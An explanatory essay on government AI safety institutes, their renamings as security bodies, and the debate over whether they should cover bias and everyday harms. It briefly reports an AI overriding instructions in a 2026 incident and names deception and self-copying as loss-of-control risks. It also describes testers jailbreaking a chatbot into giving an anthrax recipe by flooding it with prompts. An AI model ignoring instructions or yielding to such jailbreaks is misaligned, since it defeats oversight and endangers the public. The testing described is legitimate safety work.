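# AI safety mandates, their critics, and the distinction between AI safety and AI security

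## What safety and security mean, and what the AI institutes do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test the most capable AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and other governments, including Canada, Singapore, India and Australia, have since set up their own. The British and American institutes originally had "safety" in their names. Britain replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and the United States replaced it with "standards" and "innovation" in June 2025. How much these changes matter depends on what the words mean, and in AI policy "safety" and "security" each have more than one meaning.

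### Faults and adversaries

In engineering, safety concerns harm from faults and accidents, while security concerns harm that a person or group, called an adversary, causes on purpose. Aviation safety includes inspecting turbine blades for cracks and rehearsing engine failures. Airport security exists because a passenger might carry a bomb. An airline with long maintenance records can estimate how often blades crack. But a bomber studies the checkpoint and looks for a gap in it, so a year without an attack is only weak evidence about the risk in the next.

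The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American advocacy group, uses the same pair of examples. The group adds that Chinese has a single word for both ideas, *ānquán*, which is also used for AI. It claims that English is one of few languages to draw the distinction, but gives no source. The Chinese word can cover many kinds of risk. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes guidance from a Chinese standards committee on how companies should test generative AI. The committee put ethnic discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system on one list of risks, and told companies to watch for longer-term dangers such as AI that deceives people or copies itself.

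The engineering distinction applies easily to AI. Suppose a water company lets an AI system run its pumps. It is a safety failure if the system misreads a sensor and floods a street, and a security failure if a hacker causes the same flood by feeding the system false readings.

Journalists and officials often mean something else by the two words. When Britain renamed its institute, TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* said that security deals with cyberattacks, fraud and chemical weapons, and that safety is slightly broader, including misinformation and the effects of AI on society. In this usage the words differ in scope, and the source of the harm hardly matters. A person who asks for "safety" may therefore want protection from malfunctions, attention to a longer list of harms, or both. People also disagree about how long that list should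 be.

### Three senses of security

"Security" has at least three senses. One is protecting the AI system itself. A thief may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run the model without the developer's controls. A saboteur may plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. An ordinary user may find a jailbreak, an input that bypasses the model's safeguards.

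Security can also mean protecting people from someone who uses a working AI system to do harm. This is usually called misuse. For example, a fraudster can clone a voice to steal a pensioner's money without breaking into any system.

National security, a third concept, is the protection of a state and its population from hostile states, terrorism and serious crime. A fraudster who clones voices does not normally threaten it. But governments also count as national security some work that involves neither an attack on an AI system nor misuse of one, such as assessing the capabilities of a rival country's models.

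Official documents mix the three senses. The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to improve the security of AI systems, which is the first sense. It is also to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which are cases of misuse serious enough to concern the state. Finally, it is to assess "the state of international SI competition" (SI stands for super intelligence), which need not involve an attacker.

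A single test can belong under all three headings. In May 2026 The New York Times described four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The experts attacked the system by defeating its safeguards. A terrorist who did the same would be misusing it, and anthrax in a terrorist's hands is a national security problem.

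The same test also counted as safety work under the institutes' original definition. In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, governments traced the safety risks of the most advanced models to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Misuse looks like security to an engineer because it involves an adversary, but the governments that founded the institutes counted it as safety from the start.

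### The first wave

The British institute began as a taskforce. The New York Times traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It became a permanent body on 2 November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The new institute would look for dangers from AI. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, would remain with the ministry, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

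President Biden's administration placed the American institute in NIST. Japan put its own in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave because all were technical government bodies that worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They argue that this narrow remit is practical because AI will affect every sector, and the agencies that already oversee each sector are better placed to deal with most of the effects. But the most advanced models, they add, change too fast for a government to follow without a dedicated team.

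That team spends most of its time on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In early 2024 the British body, then still the AI Safety Institute, described several kinds. In a human uplift evaluation, testers measure how much an AI system helps a person with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search, because a system adds little danger if it only provides information that is already easy to find. In an agent evaluation, they give the system tools, such as a web browser, and see how far it gets on longer tasks with little supervision. A more recent example is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. According to The New York Times, the institute found in spring 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

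American testers do similar work with more emphasis on national security. By May 2026 the US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Japan chose a lighter role for its institute. As of October 2024 the institute planned to examine evaluation methods and draw on tests by partner institutes, and it had announced that it would do no research and development itself.

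Tests feed into standards, the common rules and procedures that companies can follow and that countries can recognise from one another. The institutes differ more in their work on standards. NIST has long written standards for other industries, and in 2024 the American institute published draft guidance on managing the risk of misuse. The Japanese institute matched its country's AI guidelines for business, point by point, to an earlier NIST framework. The British government left standard-setting largely to another organisation, the AI Standards Hub, and the British institute concentrated on testing methods that could support a standard. It also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

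The third part of the work is international. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute also provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Agreements between pairs of countries go into more practical detail. Under the *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, May 2026), the two countries' institutes will share findings on what frontier models can do and may exchange staff. The *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) adds work on common standards and possibly coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reports will go through the channels of the Five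 Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which both countries belong.

The bodies differ greatly in size. The New York Times reported that the British institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government money, compared with about $10 million for the American centre in 2026.

### What the institutes can make companies do

None of the three first-wave institutes can order a company to hand over a model, delay its release or repair it, so they work by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. When testers find a weakness, they report it to the developer, which usually has its own reasons to fix it. The British researchers do not learn how developers train their models, and the institute shares much of what they find only with other agencies and the companies.

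This kind of consent can lapse. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reported in October 2026 that the British institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a month earlier, the institute had disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

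The European Union took another route by giving its AI Office, part of the European Commission, a law to enforce, the AI Act. The office also tests models and takes part in the network of institutes. Its remit covers general-purpose models, those that can perform many kinds of task, and the Commission describes its purpose as guaranteeing health, safety and fundamental rights as well as legal certainty for business. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, among other duties. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it may demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. It may also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover,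 whichever is higher. The office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

The table compares five of these bodies. The entries for Japan and Singapore describe them as of October 2024. At that time, Araujo and colleagues found too little public information to judge whether Singapore's centre worked like the first-wave institutes.

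| Body | Place in government | Main role | Legal power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Tests advanced models; researches risks and safeguards | None; access by voluntary agreement |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, Department of Commerce | Tests for national security risks; assesses foreign systems; develops guidelines and voluntary standards | None; access by voluntary agreement |
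| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Examines evaluation methods; writes guidance for business | None |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Existing body with a new safety role | Research | None |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models; evaluates models | Can demand information and access, require changes and impose fines |

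The prime minister moved the British institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, in a reorganisation that broke up the ministry where the institute began.

### What Britain asked its institute to study in 2023

That ministry wrote the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and presented it to Parliament in November 2023. The stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was not to be a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe, and decisions about release would remain with others. Its early evaluations were likely to cover four areas:

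- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both good and harmful uses. The testers would measure how far a model could help someone commit cybercrime, obtain weapons, misuse biology or chemistry, or run a disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts. The list here ran from psychological effects, privacy harms and manipulation to biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
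- System safety and security, chiefly how well safeguards stand up to determined attackers and how easily someone could steal a model's weights.
- Loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer restrain an AI system. The testers would look for warning signs such as an ability to deceive operators or to copy itself without help.

The ministry took the second area seriously. It expected harms from existing systems to grow as AI spread, and it wanted some tests to take place after a model's release, using data on real use and reports of incidents. It also suggested tools for finding bias in training data and a process for the public to report harm. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, warned that AI could transform labour markets and concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, but the four areas for early evaluation included neither jobs nor the concentration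 of power.

The ministry addressed the relation between safety and security in one sentence, which placed both in scope. It did not say where one stopped and the other began, and the third area on its list combined them.

The British government began by giving one public body a fairly broad list of harms to cover and responsibility for both safety and security. Critics and later governments have contested both choices. They disagree with one another about what such a body should cover and whether it, or anyone else who works on AI, should keep safety and security separate.

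## The case for institutes confined to severe risks

The main alternative to the broad mandate of 2023 is an institute that studies only severe risks, such as AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control, and leaves bias, speech and most other social effects to others. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed the UK institute in February 2025, defended a similar position in a speech. Parts of the argument are older, and some of the best support for it is in the institute's founding document.

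### Why keep the list short

The argument starts from the size of the harm. An employer with a biased hiring tool wrongs the people it rejects, but a tribunal can later put some of that right. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could reach most of the world's population, and the deaths could not be undone. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle similarly called loss of control catastrophic and said that it "must be avoided at all costs".

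In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to the related question of how governments should prepare for AI systems that do AI research. They want policy to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms, partly because the danger is uncertain and such a limited measure does little harm if the danger turns out to be small. The same reasoning makes a short list of risks attractive for a public institute, since nobody knows how likely the worst cases are.

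Supporters can also point out that few others can run the tests. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know what would work, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that, because of this secrecy, only governments could run national security evaluations. It added that the companies building advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and that no outsider could verify the results. By contrast, the department could already name several British organisations and programmes working on societal impacts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It wanted its own institute to take on research that universities and companies could not or did not do.

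Access to models follows the same pattern. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask a released chatbot to rank job applicants and check whether it favours one group. But when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

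The staff are few and specialised. The same report described a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count recruiting such people as one of the institute's successes, since it pays less than private companies. But a chemist who can spot a workable synthesis route isn't trained to measure discrimination in mortgage lending. That work takes lawyers, social scientists and people who know how banks make lending decisions. An institute that adds the subject must either hire a second team with those skills or do the work badly.

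Kyle put most weight on the question of who has the authority to decide. The institute's staff, he told the Munich audience, "are not politicians – nor should they be". Lending shows why bias can be a political question even when the facts are clear. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan, and 50 of every 100 from another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly will approve 80 from the first group and 50 from the second. People who think fairness means equal approval rates will call this discrimination, while those who think it means equal treatment for everyone who would repay will not. No experiment can settle which view is right, and in a democracy that decision belongs to parliaments and courts. The limits of free speech are at least as contested, whereas hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make anthrax.

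The last reason is that intelligence agencies want to know what a recipient will use their secrets for, which is easier to establish when the recipient has a clear remit. Kyle said that the institute would test models from any country but could share those results only with allies, not discuss them in public. One could add a civil-liberties argument, which Kyle did not make, that many citizens would object if a body that works closely with the intelligence agencies also studied what people may say.

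### Britain drops "safety"

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025, a few days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. He said "AI Security Institute" matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He also tied the change to economic growth, arguing that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, so work on the risks would speed up adoption.

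The government described what the institute would exclude in three slightly different ways. In Munich, Kyle said in the present tense that the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. The first wording implied that nothing had changed, the second announced a limit, and the third would leave room for some peripheral work on bias.

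The additions to the institute's work were more definite. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes committed with AI. One of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. He also mentioned thieves who stole $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory to assess the scientific abilities of AI models, and would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

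Loss of human control stayed on the list, although some readers thought it had been dropped. The ministry's press release mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. In a report for Fortune, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". But in the speech, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he cited a warning from the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio that dangers might come from the models themselves. Kyle (2025) repeated the warning in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

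The institute kept working on the subject. On 30 November 2026, its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Associated Press, on WSOC-TV, 2026).

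### Was the focus always on security?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch and the taskforce before it, went further, saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". The records from 2023 and 2024 only partly support that claim.

The ministry had listed societal impacts, including bias, among the subjects of the institute's early evaluations. When the UK government launched the institute, it promised work on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. Hogarth supplied a supporting quotation for the announcement. A year later the institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, listed the use of AI to persuade and manipulate populations among the dangers to measure, along with cyberattacks and resistance to human control. Meyer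 found that it had also invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services.

Hogarth's claim is reasonable if it means that most of the effort went into security. Apart from societal impacts and loss of control, the areas in the founding document mainly concerned people who attack or misuse a system. But because the document did include societal impacts, the claim is wrong if it means that social harms were never part of the job. The Independent reported "won't change" alongside the ministry's exclusion of bias and speech, and the two are consistent only if the institute had been doing very little on those subjects. Neither Kyle nor Hogarth gave figures for how staff had divided their time.

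### The American renamings

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then promised in the next sentence that AI systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick may have meant that his predecessors had defined national security too broadly, but he gave no example of a standard that had censored anyone.

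Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". Axios also wrote that both Republicans and Democrats had regarded the institute as important, and that it had narrowly escaped major cuts earlier in the year.

Most of the AI Safety Institute's work carried over to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Lutnick called the renamed body. It would still write guidance on the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models and coordinate with other agencies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called its primary role "more or less the same". MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as keeping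 the core mission under a new name.

But the US Department of Commerce also gave the centre tasks that have little to do with preventing severe harm. The centre was to assess the state of international AI competition, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international standards. Its tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the tasks. The examples do not rule it out, but a danger that has not yet occurred is hard to demonstrate.

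The second American renaming, which put "Super Intelligence" in the centre's title, changed even less. NIST lists nearly the same tasks on the centre's official page as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI". The page gives no date for the change, but the name was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The new name follows a presidential order on the government's vocabulary, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had draft legislation for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, a title that would have been closer to the British one.

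### The international network follows

The institutes' joint network also dropped "safety" from its name. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. That November the members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and described its purpose as technical cooperation on safety research, testing and guidance.

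The network of AI safety institutes changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed on 9 December that the new name referred to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety institutes. Britain became the network's coordinator. The government said the change was meant to help the science of measurement keep up with the technology, and that public trust would help adoption. It did not mention bias, speech or censorship. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* likewise says the network has "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation.

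Some members kept "safety" in their names. In May 2026, for example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a pact with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Only the British renaming was a real attempt to create the narrow institute that the argument describes, and it fits that description imperfectly. Kyle removed bias and speech from the institute's focus so that scientists could concentrate on grave dangers, and he kept loss of control among them. Lutnick wanted to relieve industry of rules that he regarded as censorship, and he gave his centre commercial and diplomatic work alongside the security tests. Both men hoped for growth, but Kyle expected it to come from public confidence that someone was studying the risks, while Lutnick expected it to come from fewer restrictions.

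### What the reasons support

First, the argument from severity fits Kyle's list poorly. Fraud and child sexual abuse are grave crimes, but they do not threaten most people at once, and a discriminatory system in wide use could affect far more people than a deepfake theft. Apart from loss of control, the items on the list are linked by having a criminal or a hostile state behind them, rather than by severity. Severity would justify prioritising pandemics and loss of control, but it does not explain why the institute's remit should include voice-cloning fraud and exclude discrimination.

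A supporter could defend part of Kyle's list by arguing that few people outside the institute can run the tests. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in Britain, so most researchers cannot lawfully check whether a model will produce them. This shortage of other testers is probably the best reason for a specialised public body, and it explains the work on weapons well. But the same reasoning applies to any test that few others can run, whatever its subject. The institute sees some models before their release, while a university that studies bias normally has to wait until the public can use them. In 2023 the ministry wanted some evaluations of societal impacts to take place before release. If only the institute has early access, those tests will happen only if it runs them or helps someone else to run them.

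The argument about a small staff holds only while the staff is small. In 2023 the ministry expected the list of evaluation priorities to grow with the institute, and the institute could have hired social scientists as it hired chemists. The AI Security Institute has not applied the rule strictly in any case. Its research areas include how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. Both subjects reach well beyond weapons and hacking. They can still be connected to severe risks, since mass manipulation could do great damage. But once persuasion counts, it is hard to separate from misinformation, which the government had listed as a social harm in 2023.

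In his point about politicians, Kyle treats measuring a model's outputs and ruling on them as one activity. In the lending example, a scientist can report that the model approves 80 applicants from one group and 50 from the other, and that it makes no mistakes about who would repay. A court or a parliament can then decide whether the law should allow this difference. In its work on weapons, the institute already measures and leaves the decisions to others. In 2023 the ministry asked it to investigate biased outputs, and no one asked it to decide what counts as discrimination.

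Supporters of the narrow mandate can fairly reply that a scientist who measures bias must first choose which groups to compare and which gap to report, and that each choice already favours somebody's idea of fairness. Lutnick's complaint about censorship also suggests what can happen to a testing body once politicians suspect it of policing opinion. An institute that needs the support of successive governments may be wise to avoid the subject, even if it could do the measurements well. This is a serious argument for giving the work to another body, but not for abandoning it.

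Secrecy is the strongest argument for putting the work in separate institutes. Research on discrimination benefits from published data and the participation of the people affected, and a team that handles classified material can offer little of either. Ministers could still house two teams in one institute under different rules, as the original mandate seemed to allow, though partner agencies might find that less reassuring. A security remit does not guarantee cooperation. In October 2026, The Indian Express cited earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was complete.

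Most of these reasons concern who should do which work, so they justify a narrow institute only if another body takes on the rest and has the means to do it. Kyle was late to accept this condition. He and his ministry named nobody who would deal with bias in the speech and the press release, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether there was still a plan. On 24 February, in the written statement and the letter to Onwurah, Kyle said his ministry would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which was meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not say that either would test frontier models for bias, as the institute's first mandate had proposed.

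The arrangement also depended on that ministry, which the prime minister broke up in July 2026. In its fact sheet on the changes, the UK government assigned online safety and misinformation to the culture department but named no department for the work on bias in AI.

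## The objection that bias, rights and everyday harms are left out

In February 2025, Michael Birtwistle asked whether the government still had a plan for bias. He is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies how AI affects people and society, and other critics shared his concern. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk score that counted foreign nationality against them.

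Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He was mainly worried about transparency. He said that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. The ministry told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", and that it would tackle bias by supporting regulators and the market.

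Dudfield's complaint is only loosely related to the renaming, since the institute had no power to inspect training data under either name. Birtwistle's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the founding document had put bias among the first subjects for testing. Both men drew on arguments that critics had been making since 2023. The four arguments concern evidence, laboratory testing, expertise, and the gap between official values and official plans, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

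### The evidence for present harms

Two months before the Bletchley summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted the harms of AI into four groups. Accidents happen when a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, such as when a self-driving car crashes or a program that screens job applications discriminates. Misuse happens when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Supply chain harms come from making AI, such as poor working conditions or damage to the environment. Structural harms change society as a whole, such as when a few companies dominate a market. Davies and Birtwistle thought "AI safety" could reasonably cover all four.

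The critics' main argument was that researchers had shown that certain AI systems reproduce harmful biases, while claims that powerful AI might threaten humanity's existence were difficult or impossible to prove. They said that if governments defined safety mainly by extreme risks, governments would spend their effort on speculation and ignore systems already hurting people.

A strict demand for proof would exclude much of the critics' own agenda too. Davies and Birtwistle put mass unemployment in the same hard-to-prove category as existential risk, and the total effect of misinformation on democracy, one of their structural harms, is hardly easier to measure. A research institute also has a good reason to study harms for which there is little evidence. When a harm is well documented, another study may add little, and the victims mostly need someone to enforce the law. Discrimination by AI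 is no longer surprising, so it fits poorly with the UK institute's mission, which was to minimise surprise.

The evidence on severe risks has also grown since 2023. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which examines whether laws and policies respect rights, treated a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The fear that existing systems would fall outside the UK institute's scope was only partly right, because the institute tests models that millions of people use, but only for some harms.

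The argument still shows that somebody should act on discrimination now, since its victims are real and identifiable, but not that an AI testing institute should do so.

### What laboratory tests miss

A second argument is about how models are tested. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. They found that developers can game a test by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use. Testers may also examine a different version from the one the public uses, because a small change to a product can override the safety features of the underlying model.

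They thought the most basic problem was that nobody can judge a model's safety without considering how it will be used. A regulator who assesses a cancer drug knows who will take it and why. But a general-purpose model may end up in a homework app, a doctor's surgery or a benefits office, and regulators can learn little about its safety in any of these settings by testing the model on its own. The researchers also found current methods particularly poor at assessing effects on minority communities.

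The AI Security Institute replies that independent evaluations let an outsider check companies' claims and complement the companies' own tests. A later Ada Lovelace Institute study, reported in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, found evaluations useful but not enough on their own to judge products.

The strength of this argument depends on the harm. If a model writes a working program for breaking into a bank's network during a test, it can probably write the same program for a criminal, because the ability belongs to the model. Discrimination depends far more on who applies, what instructions the system has, and what managers do with its answers. The argument is therefore strong against using a laboratory test to declare a product safe, but much weaker against using one to look for dangerous abilities. Later updates are a problem for both uses, since they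 can also weaken the safeguards against weapons advice.

### Which experts to hire

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the UK institute, announced it was hiring "technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor, a professor of the ethics of data and AI, and Ewa Luger, a professor of human-data interaction, responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They agreed that the government needed technical experts, but argued that engineers working without other kinds of expertise had failed at safety before.

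Car designers once built seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and Vallor and Luger write that women died in crashes at vastly higher rates as a result. The designers of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, did not make sure that the devices read accurately on darker skin, so during the Covid pandemic the oximeters routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in some of the worst-affected groups. Vallor and Luger also write that some of the best tools for finding faults in AI, such as audits for unjust outputs, came from teams that included social scientists, philosophers and designers.

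The critics then asked who should answer questions that aren't technical. The summit's organisers wanted advanced AI to stay aligned with "our values and intentions", but engineers aren't trained to say whose values those are.

The oximeter is their best example because its flaw was a plain error. Nobody wants the device to work worse on dark skin, but the designers lacked a colleague who would have thought to check. Parliament did not have to settle any dispute about fairness before someone could test it properly, so Peter Kyle's argument that scientists should leave bias to politicians does not apply to a case like this.

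The question of whose values should prevail is a weaker reason to hire different staff. An ethicist has no more authority than a chemist to decide it, although she might notice a choice that the chemist had taken for granted. The UK institute later recruited more widely than the taskforce's announcement suggested, but mainly for knowledge of severe risks.

### Values without means

The fourth argument concerns the difference between what governments said and what they planned to do. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, noted that the British founding document warned of unaccountable power in a few hands. In a declaration in New Delhi in December 2023, 29 countries went much further and promised AI rooted in democratic values, human rights, dignity and privacy. Deepak P found "hardly any visible effort" to work out how to reach these goals.

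Of the measures left out, Deepak P most wanted transparency, and he described three kinds. A developer can publish a system's code and training data, disclose the system's goal (such as higher profit or less waste), or give a reason for each decision. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government, but that gives a rejected job applicant none of these kinds of transparency. Deepak P feared that companies would sell harmful systems as "safe AI" as long as the harm stayed out of sight, and he suspected that technology bosses liked the idea of safety because it did not threaten their dominance.

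He was a little hard on the British document, which did propose some practical steps against bias and did not offer companies an official seal of safety. His evidence from the European Union is thin. He compares the wording of a 2021 draft of the AI Act with a press release from December 2023, and concludes that the focus had shifted from the safety of people to the safety of AI. But the sentence he quotes from the press release also mentions fundamental rights and democracy.

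Later events support him on Britain. The goal of addressing bias had no legal duty or budget behind it, so Kyle could easily take it out of the institute's focus without asking Parliament to change any law.

### A hiring system that discriminates

Deepak P gives the example of a person whom an AI system rejects for a job for reasons that correlate with gender or race. An invented case shows who could discover the problem. Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications, half of them from women, and screens them with a tool that a software firm built on a general-purpose model. The firm told the model to prefer people with unbroken work histories. Nobody told it to consider sex, but the tool passes 130 men and 70 women to a manager, and many of the women it rejects had taken time off to raise children. The rejected applicants receive an email that gives no reasons.

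The UK institute's tests for severe risks would not detect this problem, because this tool could use a model with excellent safeguards against weapons advice and hacking.

A test for bias would do better, but it might also miss the problem. One common method is to submit the same CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the scores. This would expose a model that marked women down for being women. In the retailer's case the two scores would match, because both copies would contain the same career gap. The discrimination comes from the combination of the firm's instruction and the applicants' work histories, and a tester with access only to the model wouldn't have either. An auditor with the retailer's records would quickly find that 26 percent of the men passed, compared with 14 percent of the women.

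The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) separates AI that performs one specific task from AI built on a large general-purpose model. A program that only scores benefit claims for fraud belongs to the first group, so an institute that tests frontier models has no reason to examine it.

British law does cover the retailer. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone but puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate, and a rejected applicant can go to an employment tribunal. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand to know how the tool uses personal data and can fine the retailer for breaking data protection law. A public body that used AI to select benefit claims for investigation would also have to consider how its policy affected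 different groups.

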